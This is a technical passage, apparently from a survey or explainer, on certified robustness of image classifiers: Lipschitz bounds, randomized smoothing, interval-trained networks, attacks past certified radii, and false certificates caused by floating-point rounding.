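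Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34 at the same image, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. At a distance of 0.3, the original class can trail another class by at most 0.08, and at 0.48 by at most 0.34. A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless we also know how quickly it can fall.

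Past R, though, the bound no longer guarantees the label, so the margin's gradual decline helps only a system that checks the margin before acting. If a system acts only when the winning class leads by at least t, a wrong label can't trigger an action within (M + t)/K of x.

The bound also does not imply that a label is correct, at any distance from x. If the label at x is wrong, the slope limit sets a minimum distance from x before it could change to the right one. Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates can help an attacker, who can use R to rule out perturbations that are too small to change the label.

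### The strip around a verified box

A global constant also extends a proof about a whole box. Suppose a verifier has proved that the margin is at least m everywhere on the box. Take an input x′ at distance t outside it, and let p be the nearest point of the box. The margin at p is at least m, so the margin at x′ is at least m − K·t. The prediction therefore holds in a strip of width

m / K

around the box.

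With m = 0.4 and a global constant K of 80, the strip is 0.005 wide. If K were 4, it would be 0.1 wide. On an 8-bit image, the 0.005 strip covers inputs with one colour value one brightness step outside the box, a distance of 0.0039, but not inputs with two such values, which are 0.0055 away. The 0.1 strip would cover inputs with up to 650 values one step outside the box.

These widths are ℓ₂ distances, so a developer who wants to widen the box must divide them by √d, as in the earlier conversion between norms. For a 32×32 colour image, a strip 0.1 wide widens the box by 0.0018 on each side, which is less than half a brightness step. For a controller with five inputs, such as an ACAS Xu network, the same strip widens the box by 0.045 on each side.

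The strip also depends on the size of the box the developer verified, and there is no strip if that box is the largest possible. This was true of the earlier network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where the verified box had half-width 1 and m is 0. On a box of half-width 0.9, the lowest value of y is 0.2. The slope of y never exceeds √2, so the strip is 0.14 wide and in this case extends exactly to the nearest violation.

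### The circularity of local constants

A local constant is usually much smaller than a global one, because the steepest slope may be far from the box. But a constant measured only on the verified box can't be used in the formula, because the argument for the strip relies on the slope between p and x′, and x′ is outside the box. For example, the margin m₂ has a slope of 0 throughout [−1, 1], so a constant measured there would give an infinitely wide strip, while the real strip is 0.001 wide.

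Justifying a strip of 0.1 therefore requires a proof that the local constant is at most 4 on the box widened by 0.1. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the equivalent condition for a single input, which is that the local constant must hold for every pair of points in the ball being certified.

One can avoid this circularity by choosing a width w and proving a Lipschitz constant for the box widened by w. The guarantee then extends to a strip around the original box whose width is the smaller of w and m divided by that constant. For example, if m is 0.4 and the constant is 10 on the box widened by 0.1, the strip is 0.04 wide. But this requires a new proof about inputs outside the original box, so it enlarges the verified region and leaves the same question open beyond the new edge.

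Global constants avoid this problem and require less computation to use. Leino and colleagues point out that a global constant can be computed once, after training, whereas a local one must be recomputed for every new input. However, it is difficult to find a global constant small enough to be useful.

### Why global bounds are loose

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so people usually compute an upper bound by multiplying the constants of its layers. This works because the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. A linear layer's constant is the norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, so ten linear layers of norm 2 with ReLUs between them have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

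A network's slope reaches the product of its layers' norms only if the input to each layer changes in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose the odd layers double the first of two values and halve the second, while the even layers do the opposite. Each layer has norm 2, so the bound for ten layers is 1,024. But each pair of layers cancels out, so the network returns its input unchanged and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. A margin of 0.4 then gives a strip about 0.0004 wide using the bound, compared with 0.4 using the true constant.

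In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on trained networks between the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and the steepest slope that a gradient-based search found within 0.15 of an input. The networks included ResNet-110, an ordinary deep image classifier, and LiResNet, which was designed to keep this product small. Some were trained on images with added noise of standard deviation σ.

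| Network | σ in training | Local estimate | Product of layer constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ |
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

For ResNet-110 trained without noise, the product is about 100 million times the local estimate. A margin of 1 would give a certified radius of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ with the product, and 0.003 if the local estimate were a proven bound. Training with heavy noise cut the local estimate by a factor of about 60 but raised the product more than fivefold, so a smaller product doesn't mean that a network is smoother near real images.

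The local estimates are not proven bounds. A search can miss the steepest point, and Delattre and colleagues say that their local figures can't be used for certification. The true global constant may also be well above the local estimates, since the search covered only small neighbourhoods. The comparison shows only that the global constant lies between the two columns.

A global bound need not be this loose. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of points for one network, some other function gives the same labels and certifies the same points with a global constant. The score of the function they construct grows at a constant rate with distance from the boundary between differently labelled points. They don't prove that training will find such a function.

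In experiments on three image datasets, training against the global bound brought it much closer to the network's real slope. A search found slopes equal to 83% of the bound on MNIST (handwritten digits), 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, so even the loosest bound was at most about twice the true global constant. The average local slope near test images was much lower, between 6% and 35% of the bound. A network with a tight global bound may therefore have much wider error-free strips around its data than anyone can prove from that bound.

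### Networks built to have a constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the product is 1 however many layers there are. Orthogonal matrices have a constant of 1 because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Most designs use matrices that are orthogonal or nearly so.

Brau and colleagues classify the designs by where they apply the constraint. The earliest approach adds a penalty to the training loss for weight matrices that are not orthogonal. The penalty only brings the matrices close to orthogonality, so this approach loses the strict guarantee. Other designs compute each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula whose result always has a norm of at most 1. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square matrix. In two dimensions it produces a rotation whose angle is learned during training. A third approach starts with orthogonal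 matrices and restricts the training algorithm to steps that keep them orthogonal.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the third approach and scales it to networks with up to two billion parameters. The rest of the network also has to stay within the limit. ReLU does, but it erases differences between negative values, so LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. Image networks normally combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, a weighted sum that slides across the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses the orthogonal matrices to combine neighbouring pixels. The certificate assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can invalidate it.

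A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not produce useful radii by itself. In an ordinary network, multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten, leaving the radius unchanged. With the constant fixed at 1, the scores can't be scaled up this way, so the margin is √2 times the certified radius. Brau and colleagues warn that if training ignores the margin, the certificates may be correct but have radii close to zero.

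A common remedy is to subtract an offset of √2·ε from the correct class's score during training, where ε is the radius to be certified. For ε = 36/255, the usual ℓ₂ benchmark, the offset is 0.20, so the loss becomes small only if the correct class leads by clearly more than 0.20. Hu and colleagues trained their ImageNet models for radii up to 1.5 times the test radius, so some images should still have margin left at the edge of the verified region.

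### Accuracy and certified accuracy

Brau and colleagues decline to rank the designs, because the best choice depends on the computing budget and the target radius. The table gives some CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, from a comparison by Hu and colleagues. AOL (2022) uses almost-orthogonal layers, and BRONet (2025) is built from reflections.

| Network | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Certified at 72/255 (0.28) | Certified at 108/255 (0.42) |
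|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The radii are small: changing every colour value by one brightness step already takes a CIFAR-10 image outside the 36/255 ball.

For inputs beyond a design radius of 36/255, the last two columns matter most. The smaller LipNeXt network is ahead of AOL by 9 points at 36/255 but behind it by almost 6 at 108/255. A developer who is sure that perturbations stay below 0.14 would choose the smaller LipNeXt, but if they may be three times as large, AOL gives a better guarantee, although its ordinary accuracy is 13 points lower. The larger LipNeXt beats both at every radius, but it was also trained on generated images. More data generally helps.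 Doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to a study that Brau and colleagues cite.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt has an accuracy of 57.0%, with 41.2% certified at a radius of 36/255. A second model, trained for a radius of 1, has an accuracy of 41.0%, with 22.4% certified. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues was more accurate at its lowest noise level, but a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 needs only one run to certify an image.

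### What a small constant costs

Part of the lost accuracy comes from the limit on slope. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than D, because the decision boundary must pass between them. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can give two very similar images different labels, but only with tiny margins, because it can't change its scores as steeply as an ordinary network can.

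Requiring a global Lipschitz bound also restricts the choice of architecture. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no global Lipschitz constant, because they multiply the input by itself and so become steeper as its values grow. Luo and colleagues describe a variant that compares inputs by distance instead of multiplication. It has a finite constant, but the known bound grows with the length of the input sequence. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

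The guarantees are also mostly limited to ℓ₂ distance. Leino and colleagues found that multiplying layer norms gives a loose bound for the ℓ∞ norm, and an ℓ₂ certificate converted to that norm guarantees little.

### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino and colleagues use the global constant at run time as well as in training. Their networks have an extra output, written ⊥, which means that the network abstains. Its score is the highest value that any rival could reach, relative to the predicted class, if the input moved by ε in the worst direction. If the predicted class doesn't beat that score, the network abstains. In terms of the margin, it answers only when

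M > K·ε,

so every answer has a certified radius of at least ε.

These networks therefore satisfy the form of global robustness that allows abstention, in which any two inputs within 2ε of each other get the same label unless at least one gets ⊥. This holds because each answered input is more than ε from the boundary, so two inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. Leino and colleagues state the result for a total distance of ε, with the network answering only when the radius exceeds ε/2.

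For an input x with certified radius R, a network that abstains when its margin is below K·ε is guaranteed to give its original answer only within R − ε of x. Farther out, the margin may drop below that threshold. The network can't give a different answer within R + ε, because the margin would first have to fall by M to reach the decision boundary and then rise by more than K·ε on the other side. With R = 0.24 and ε = 0.14, the original answer is guaranteed up to a distance of 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.38 the network either gives that answer or abstains, and it can give a different one only beyond 0.38.

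This guarantee is the closest to graceful degradation of any based on a global constant. As an input moves away from x along any path, the network must abstain for some distance before it can return another label, which gives the rest of the system a chance to react. The guarantee also holds for untested inputs.

Certifying with a global Lipschitz bound also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, the network of Leino and colleagues would label 77.0% of test images correctly without abstention, compared with 85.7% for a standard network of similar size. It both correctly labels and certifies only 58.4% of test images, so it abstains on 18.6% of them despite having the right label, even though the images are unaltered. For the larger LipNeXt network in the table, the figure is 11%.

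The check is fast. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours for the same network design.

### Abstention and inputs from outside the domain

Whether the network abstains depends only on the margin, so it may not abstain on every unrealistic input. Leino and colleagues write that ideally the abstaining band, where inputs are labelled ⊥, would contain only points off the data manifold, meaning away from realistic inputs.

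The linear classifier from the first section shows that the certified radius can be large even at an input unlike the training data. With w = (3, 4), b = −2.5 and ε = 0.1, the classifier abstains on inputs within 0.1 of its boundary line. Suppose all its training inputs had values between 0 and 1. The input (100, 100) is far outside that range, but it is 139.5 from the boundary, so the classifier does not abstain, and the certified radius is far larger than that of any training input. The certificate is correct, because the predicted label stays the same throughout the ball of that radius.

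Image networks aren't linear and pixel values are bounded, so the effect will be less extreme. But the certifier can't detect it, because Tobler and colleagues' program certifies a prediction from the list of scores alone. A photograph of a ship and a photograph of an object from no known class get the same certificate if they produce the same scores.

The slope limit helps little with such inputs, because they are usually far from any certified one. In the earlier example of a half-black, half-white image, moving the dividing line by one pixel changed the image by an ℓ₂ distance of 9.8. Over that distance, even a network with a constant of 1 could change its margin by up to 13.9, while it needs a margin of only 0.20 for a certificate at 36/255. The network may keep its label, abstain, or return another label with a valid certificate. To limit how much accuracy a network loses when its inputs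 come from a new source, we need a different kind of guarantee, based on the size of the shift.

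## How far beyond the certified radius errors are found

A certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest error. To learn more about the actual distance, researchers attack the network, which means searching for a small perturbation that changes its prediction. If the search finds one at distance D from the input, the true radius r* can't be larger than D, so

R ≤ r* ≤ D.

The gap between R and D is the sum of the certificate's shortfall below r* and the search's overshoot above it. Suppose R is 0.5 and a search finds an error at 0.9, so the gap is 0.4. If r* is 0.6, the certificate is nearly tight, the search was poor, and errors begin soon after the edge of the certified region. If r* is 0.85, the search was good and there is a wide error-free strip beyond the edge. An attack can therefore show that the nearest error is no farther away than D, but a failed attack doesn't show that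 the space beyond the edge is safe.

### Smoothed classifiers

Cohen and colleagues attacked one of their own smoothed ImageNet classifiers (σ = 0.25). Among the images that the classifier labelled correctly and certified, they found an error within 1.5 times each image's certified radius for 17%, and within twice the radius for 53%.

For a smoothed linear classifier, R is exact, so a perfect search would have found an error for every image at both distances. The lower figures mean that the classifier was more robust than this worst case, that the search missed errors, or both. The search probably missed some, because it took only 20 steps and increased the base network's average loss on noisy copies, whereas an error requires a rival class to win the vote. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and leave effective attacks outside the scope of their paper. Their percentages are therefore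 minimums, but they show that r* is at most twice R for more than half of the images.

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked smoothed classifiers on three datasets and, after finding an error, moved it as close to the original image as they could. Their main measure, defined in an appendix, is the median across successful searches of (D − R)/R, the error's distance beyond the certified radius as a share of that radius.

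| Dataset | σ | Successful searches | Median distance D | Median excess over R | Images with an error within that excess (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 2.02 | 82% | 45% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 2.23 | 90% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 1.26 | 56% | 48% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 31% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 1.43 | 157% | 26% |

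An excess of 56% means that the error was at 1.56R, and 157% means 2.57R. These medians leave out failed searches, which matters most on ImageNet, where the search failed for 48% of the images at σ = 1. If the nearest errors for those images are all farther away than the ones the search found, the median over all images is close to the largest excess recorded. The last column accounts for failed searches by giving half the success rate. Half of the successful searches ended at or below the median excess, so at least this share of the attacked images has an error that close.

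Failed searches are weak evidence of robustness here. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an older and simpler attack, succeeded on 91% of ImageNet images at σ = 1, although its errors were farther away, with a median excess of 188%. The newer attack could therefore probably have found errors for many of the images on which it failed if it had used other settings. Cullen and colleagues suggest this too, and propose increasing the maximum step size.

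The measured distance to errors depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, five attacks on the same smoothed classifier found errors at median distances 56%, 72%, 432%, 493% and 504% beyond the certified radius, with success rates between 88% and 98%. Someone who ran only the last three would conclude that errors typically begin at five or six times the certified radius. The best attack found them at about one and a half times, and a better search might find them closer still.

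Two choices Cullen and colleagues made lengthen the reported distances. First, they considered only attack settings that succeeded on more than 90% of images and picked the one with the smallest median excess. Where no setting reached 90%, they picked the one with the highest success rate. Allowing more failures would have given shorter distances. Second, they counted an error only if the wrong class led the vote by a statistically clear amount, so that the wrong label had its own certificate. The point where the label first changes is therefore slightly nearer than D.

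The excess over R can also give false reassurance, because the distance itself may be tiny. The median D on ImageNet is 1.14, more than twice the typical certified radius. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, that distance changes each value by three quarters of one brightness step. Spread the same way, the typical error at the same noise level changes each value by about 4 steps on CIFAR-10 and about 18 on MNIST.

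### Small radii and large percentages

Dividing by R makes the excess very sensitive to small certified radii. Cullen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 attack on a larger network trained with MACER, a method intended to increase certified radii. At σ = 0.25 the median distance to an error was 0.83, the same as for the earlier network at σ = 0.5. But the median excess was 2,308% instead of 56%, because the certified radii in this experiment were about a tenth of the earlier ones. At σ = 1 the median excess reached 12,654%, again because the certified radii were much smaller and not because errors were much farther away.

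Within a single test set, CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Cullen and colleagues also found that the excess grew as the winning class's share of the votes fell. For inputs with small certified radii, the first error found therefore tends to lie proportionally farther beyond the radius, so multiplying every R by the same factor won't reliably estimate the distance to an error.

Because R grows with the number of noisy copies, the excess also depends on the computing budget. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used only 200 copies per input because each requires running a large language model. For one combination of model and dataset, the median certified radius at σ = 0.25 was 0.456, the maximum for 200 votes, reached when all of them agree. With 100,000 votes, the maximum would be about 0.95. An error at distance 1.0 would be 119% beyond the maximum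 radius for 200 votes and 5% beyond the one for 100,000.

### Networks trained for interval certificates

A deterministic certificate is usually a yes or no at a radius fixed in advance. Researchers then compare certified accuracy with accuracy under attack at that same radius. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) makes this comparison for the main certified training methods, with well-tuned settings for each method and the same verifier for all. Two of these methods, IBP and MTL-IBP, show the range. IBP trains the network on the worst case that interval bound propagation allows. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted mix of that worst case and the errors an attack finds, which puts less pressure on the network to keep its interval bounds tight.

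| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Failed certifications with a real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 97% |
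| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% | 89% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% | 87% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP network labels 67.49% of images correctly and the verifier certifies 55.99%, so 11.50% are correct but not certified. The attack finds an error within the radius for 11.39% of the test set, which is 99% of these uncertified images. The other 0.11% are undecided, compared with 3.28% for MTL-IBP.

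If an interval-trained network labels an image correctly but the verifier can't certify it at a given radius, there is almost always an error within that radius. With smoothing, by contrast, an input with a small certified radius may have no error until many times that distance.

But these figures concern the images that failed. For the 55.99% that passed, they show only that the nearest error is farther than 2/255. It could be at 2.1/255 or at 20/255, and the accuracies would be the same, because Mao and colleagues compared certified and attacked accuracy only at the radius used in training. Some of the certified images probably have errors just beyond 2/255, since the images that failed have true radii between 0 and 2/255 and it would be surprising if the others all had true radii well above that. Training treats 2/255 as a target, however, so the pattern below that radius may not continue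 above it.

Mao and colleagues counted how many neurons switch on or off among 50 noisy copies of an MNIST image. Each switch changes the network's slope, so with fewer switches the function is more regular and attacks that follow the slope work better. At a radius of 0.1, an interval-trained network had about a third as many switching neurons as a network trained on strong attacks, which is one reason to trust the attacked accuracies for certified networks. They repeated the count at 0.3 for the networks trained at 0.1, one of the few measurements taken past a training radius. Networks trained for the larger radius did not necessarily have fewer switching neurons. By this measure, a network need not become unusually irregular outside the region it was trained for, although the count doesn't measure how far away the errors are.

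The images that fail are largely the same for every method. Across six certified networks trained on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, 93 of the 10,000 test images failed certification in all six. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would be zero. At a radius of 0.3, the number was 452, and the expected number was again zero. The distance to the nearest error therefore seems to depend a good deal on the image, not only on the network or the proof.

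Certificates can be very loose for networks trained without certification in mind. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacks, and it kept 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255, better than any of their certified networks. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images they tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. Such a network may have error-free balls around most images, but there is no certified radius from which to measure the distance to errors.

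### Global Lipschitz certificates

Certificates based on a global Lipschitz constant underestimate robustness by more than those of interval-trained networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained for this kind of certificate at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.141. The certifier proved 46.1% of the predictions robust, whether or not they were correct. Attacks changed the prediction for at least 33.4% of the images, leaving 20.5% undecided. At least 62% of the predictions that failed certification could therefore be changed within the radius, compared with 99% of the failures on correctly labelled images for the interval-trained network. Murray interprets the undecided images as a sign that the Lipschitz bound is loose on this dataset.

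### Closing the gap with a complete verifier

If the network is small enough, a complete verifier can find the true radius to any precision. The search starts with a radius known to be safe and a larger one known to contain an error, tests the radius halfway between them, and repeats on the narrower range. If the first two radii are 0 and 0.1, ten tests narrow the range to 0.0001. The largest radius that passed becomes the certified radius R, and the nearest error is at most 0.0001 beyond it.

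An experiment by Jin and colleagues gives such near-exact radii for some images, although they designed it for another purpose. They attacked an MNIST classifier with 100 hidden neurons, increasing the perturbation in steps of 10⁻⁵ until the label changed. They then used a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which is complete in exact arithmetic, to check whether the label held out to that distance. It never did, but the verifier certified that it did for 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.8%.

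Jin and colleagues attribute these wrong answers to rounding. If they are right, the attack found an error at almost exactly the true radius of each of the 1,531 images, practically at the certified edge. The verifier did not confirm the distance for the remaining images, so their nearest errors may be closer than the ones the attack found.

### Errors just inside the edge

Those 1,531 wrong answers are also false certificates. Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers in floating-point formats, which round them to a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and the 64-bit format keeps about sixteen. Murray points out that rounding can affect both the certificate calculation and the network's own output.

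The effect is usually tiny. In one example from Jin and colleagues, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius of a linear classifier was 333.6087764918925, and they found an error at 333.6087764918924. Such errors are common for linear classifiers, where the radius is meant to be exact. On random linear classifiers, their success rate at finding errors within the computed radius levelled off at about 50%. They attribute this to rounding, which makes the computed radius too large about half the time. That figure uses distances computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When they required proof that the true distance was within the claimed radius, the rate fell to about 5%.

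Jin and colleagues also report attack success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but rounding is probably not the main reason. The search tried 1,000 perturbations per image and counted a success if any of them changed the vote, so random fluctuation in the votes had 1,000 chances to produce a success. The rate was highest with 100 votes per prediction and fell to about 5% with 10,000. They note that they did not separate their successes from the failures that smoothing already allows for.

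Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed constant from every radius is not a safe correction, however the constant is chosen, because the rounding error grows with the number of inputs and operations. A constant that is ample for one model can be far too small for another. They constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by as much as 1,000. An error that large takes extreme numbers. The inputs were 3.3 billion each and the radius was above 10¹⁶, so the relative error was still tiny.

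Their repair is rounded interval arithmetic. The computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up after every operation, and reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero, but they tested it only on linear models.

### Rounding inside the network

Careful arithmetic in the certifier isn't enough if the network itself rounds. Murray tested the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which computes in exact fractions and comes with a formal proof of correctness, on the three image networks for which they had built it. A search still found false certificates for all three. They occurred at points very close to a decision boundary and at extremely small radii:

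| Number format of the network | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

One brightness step in a pixel value is 0.0039. The largest of these radii in the 32-bit format is about 2,000 times smaller. In the 16-bit format, which people use to save memory and time, some radii are larger than one step.

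Murray then searched around ordinary test images at the radii that Tobler and colleagues had used to evaluate the networks, 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificates. The search allowed only images with whole brightness steps. The networks' 32-bit rounding errors are very small, and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

That result depends on who made the network. Murray altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.09 and then subtracting it gives 0.0625. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius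 that got a different label. Similar changes to the other two networks produced false certificates for 2.5% of certified images on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. These figures are minimums because the search can miss errors.

A larger Lipschitz constant can't repair this. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as it runs on a computer has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead keeps the constant K of the ideal network and calculates a separate limit, E, on how much rounding can reduce the margin anywhere in the ball. The certifier accepts an input with margin M at radius ε only if

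M > K·ε + E.

If E were the same at every radius, this would reduce the certified radius from M/K to (M − E)/K. The new check rejected every false certificate the searches had found.

For 32-bit networks, the share of test images with a certificate fell from 95.7% to 95.5% on MNIST, from 83.7% to 82.2% on Fashion MNIST, and from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and CIFAR-10 inputs are long vectors compared with the small certified radius, so E is on average slightly larger than K·ε. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring its actual rounding errors raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. If the deployed network itself uses 64-bit arithmetic, the repair loses no certificates. In 16-bit arithmetic, E is so large that the method certifies nothing.

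## What share of inputs beyond the edge is misclassified

An attack searches for the nearest error. A network can misclassify an input just outside the verified region and still classify almost every other input there correctly, because the errors may fill only a tiny part of the space. If a system is exposed to random noise but not to attackers, the size of that part matters more than the distance to the nearest error.

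### Widening a box

The network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) meets its requirement, y ≥ 0, on a box of half-width 1 but on no wider box. On the box of half-width 1.1, y is negative wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2. Those inputs form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 0.2 and an area of 0.02. The box has an area of 2.2² = 4.84, so 0.41% of it violates the requirement. The worst output is −0.2, and the average output over the triangle is about −0.07.

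For a box widened by t on each side, the same calculation gives a failing share of

t² / (2(1 + t)²).

The misclassified share is 0.005% at t = 0.01 and 5.6% at t = 0.5. It starts at zero and grows slowly, although the first error lies at the edge.

With more inputs, the failing corner takes up less of the box. For the five-input function y = 5 − ReLU(x₁ + … + x₅), widening the box from 1 to 1.1 makes only about 5 in a million inputs fail. The worst output is −0.5, which is a larger failure than with fewer inputs.

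### A flat boundary in many dimensions

Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance R. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the image's d values. Only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That component is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however large d is. The noise as a whole has a typical length of L = σ√d, which grows with d. A noisy copy crosses the boundary when the component exceeds R, and the chance of that is

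Φ(−R/σ) = Φ(−R√d / L).

A 32×32 colour image has d = 3,072 dimensions, so √d is about 55.4. Noise of length 10R crosses the decision boundary with probability Φ(−5.54), or about 1.5 in 100 million, and noise of length 30R crosses it with probability Φ(−1.85), or about 3%.

| Image | Values (d) | Share failing at L = 10R | At L = 30R | At L = 100R | L at which 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 grey | 784 | 0.26% | 18% | 39% | 12R |
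| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 1.5 in 100 million | 3.2% | 29% | 24R |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | about 10⁻³⁸ | 0.005% | 167R |

At L = 1.1R, random noise has less than a one in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of changing the 32×32 image's label, while an attacker who chooses the direction can always change it. The chance was much higher for the two-dimensional linear classifier in the first section, where random noise only 2% longer than R changed the label 6.3% of the time.

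A certificate doesn't imply that the boundary is flat, so only experiments can show whether the figures in the table apply to trained networks.

### How closely trained networks match

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compsared random and worst-case perturbations by searching for the smallest combination of m random directions that changed the label. If m equals the input dimension d, this is an ordinary attack, and if m is 1, it is noise along a single random line. For a flat boundary, the perturbation should be about √(d/m) times the distance to the nearest error.

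The same scaling provably holds, up to constant factors, for boundaries that curve gently enough. The condition is strict when m is 1. For a 32×32 colour image, a ball with a radius more than 15,000 times the distance to the nearest error would have to fit against the boundary on each side.

On four image classifiers, with m between d/4 and d/100, the average measured perturbation was within 10% of the predicted length, and within 4% for the two ImageNet networks. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 34% on MNIST. These measurements don't extend to a single random direction, but *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives bounds for fully random noise and finds that they accurately predict the robustness of deep networks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues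 (2020), reports that most networks in practical use change their label only under noise with a very large variance.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the calculation backwards. If a share μ of noisy copies fails and the boundary is flat, the nearest error is at distance

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is the radius formula of randomized smoothing with pA = 1 − μ, but here it only predicts the distance to the base classifier's nearest error and does not guarantee it. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, D is 0.23, while the typical noise vector on a 32×32 colour image has length 5.54. A network that misclassifies 1% of these noisy inputs should therefore have an error more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy input is.

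To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then searched for its nearest error with PGD. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the error they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction, but the prediction can still be far off for a single image. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies received the label "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

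The network that deviated most had been adversarially trained, meaning it was trained on the errors an attack finds. Its nearest errors were farther away than expected from its error rate in noise. Estimating that rate from the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary, would therefore give too low a number. Certified training also pushes errors away from the training images, so the same may be true of certified networks.

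A network trained to resist small perturbations can be less accurate than an ordinary network under larger ones. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small ℓ∞ perturbations, apparently because it had learned to round each pixel towards black or white. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

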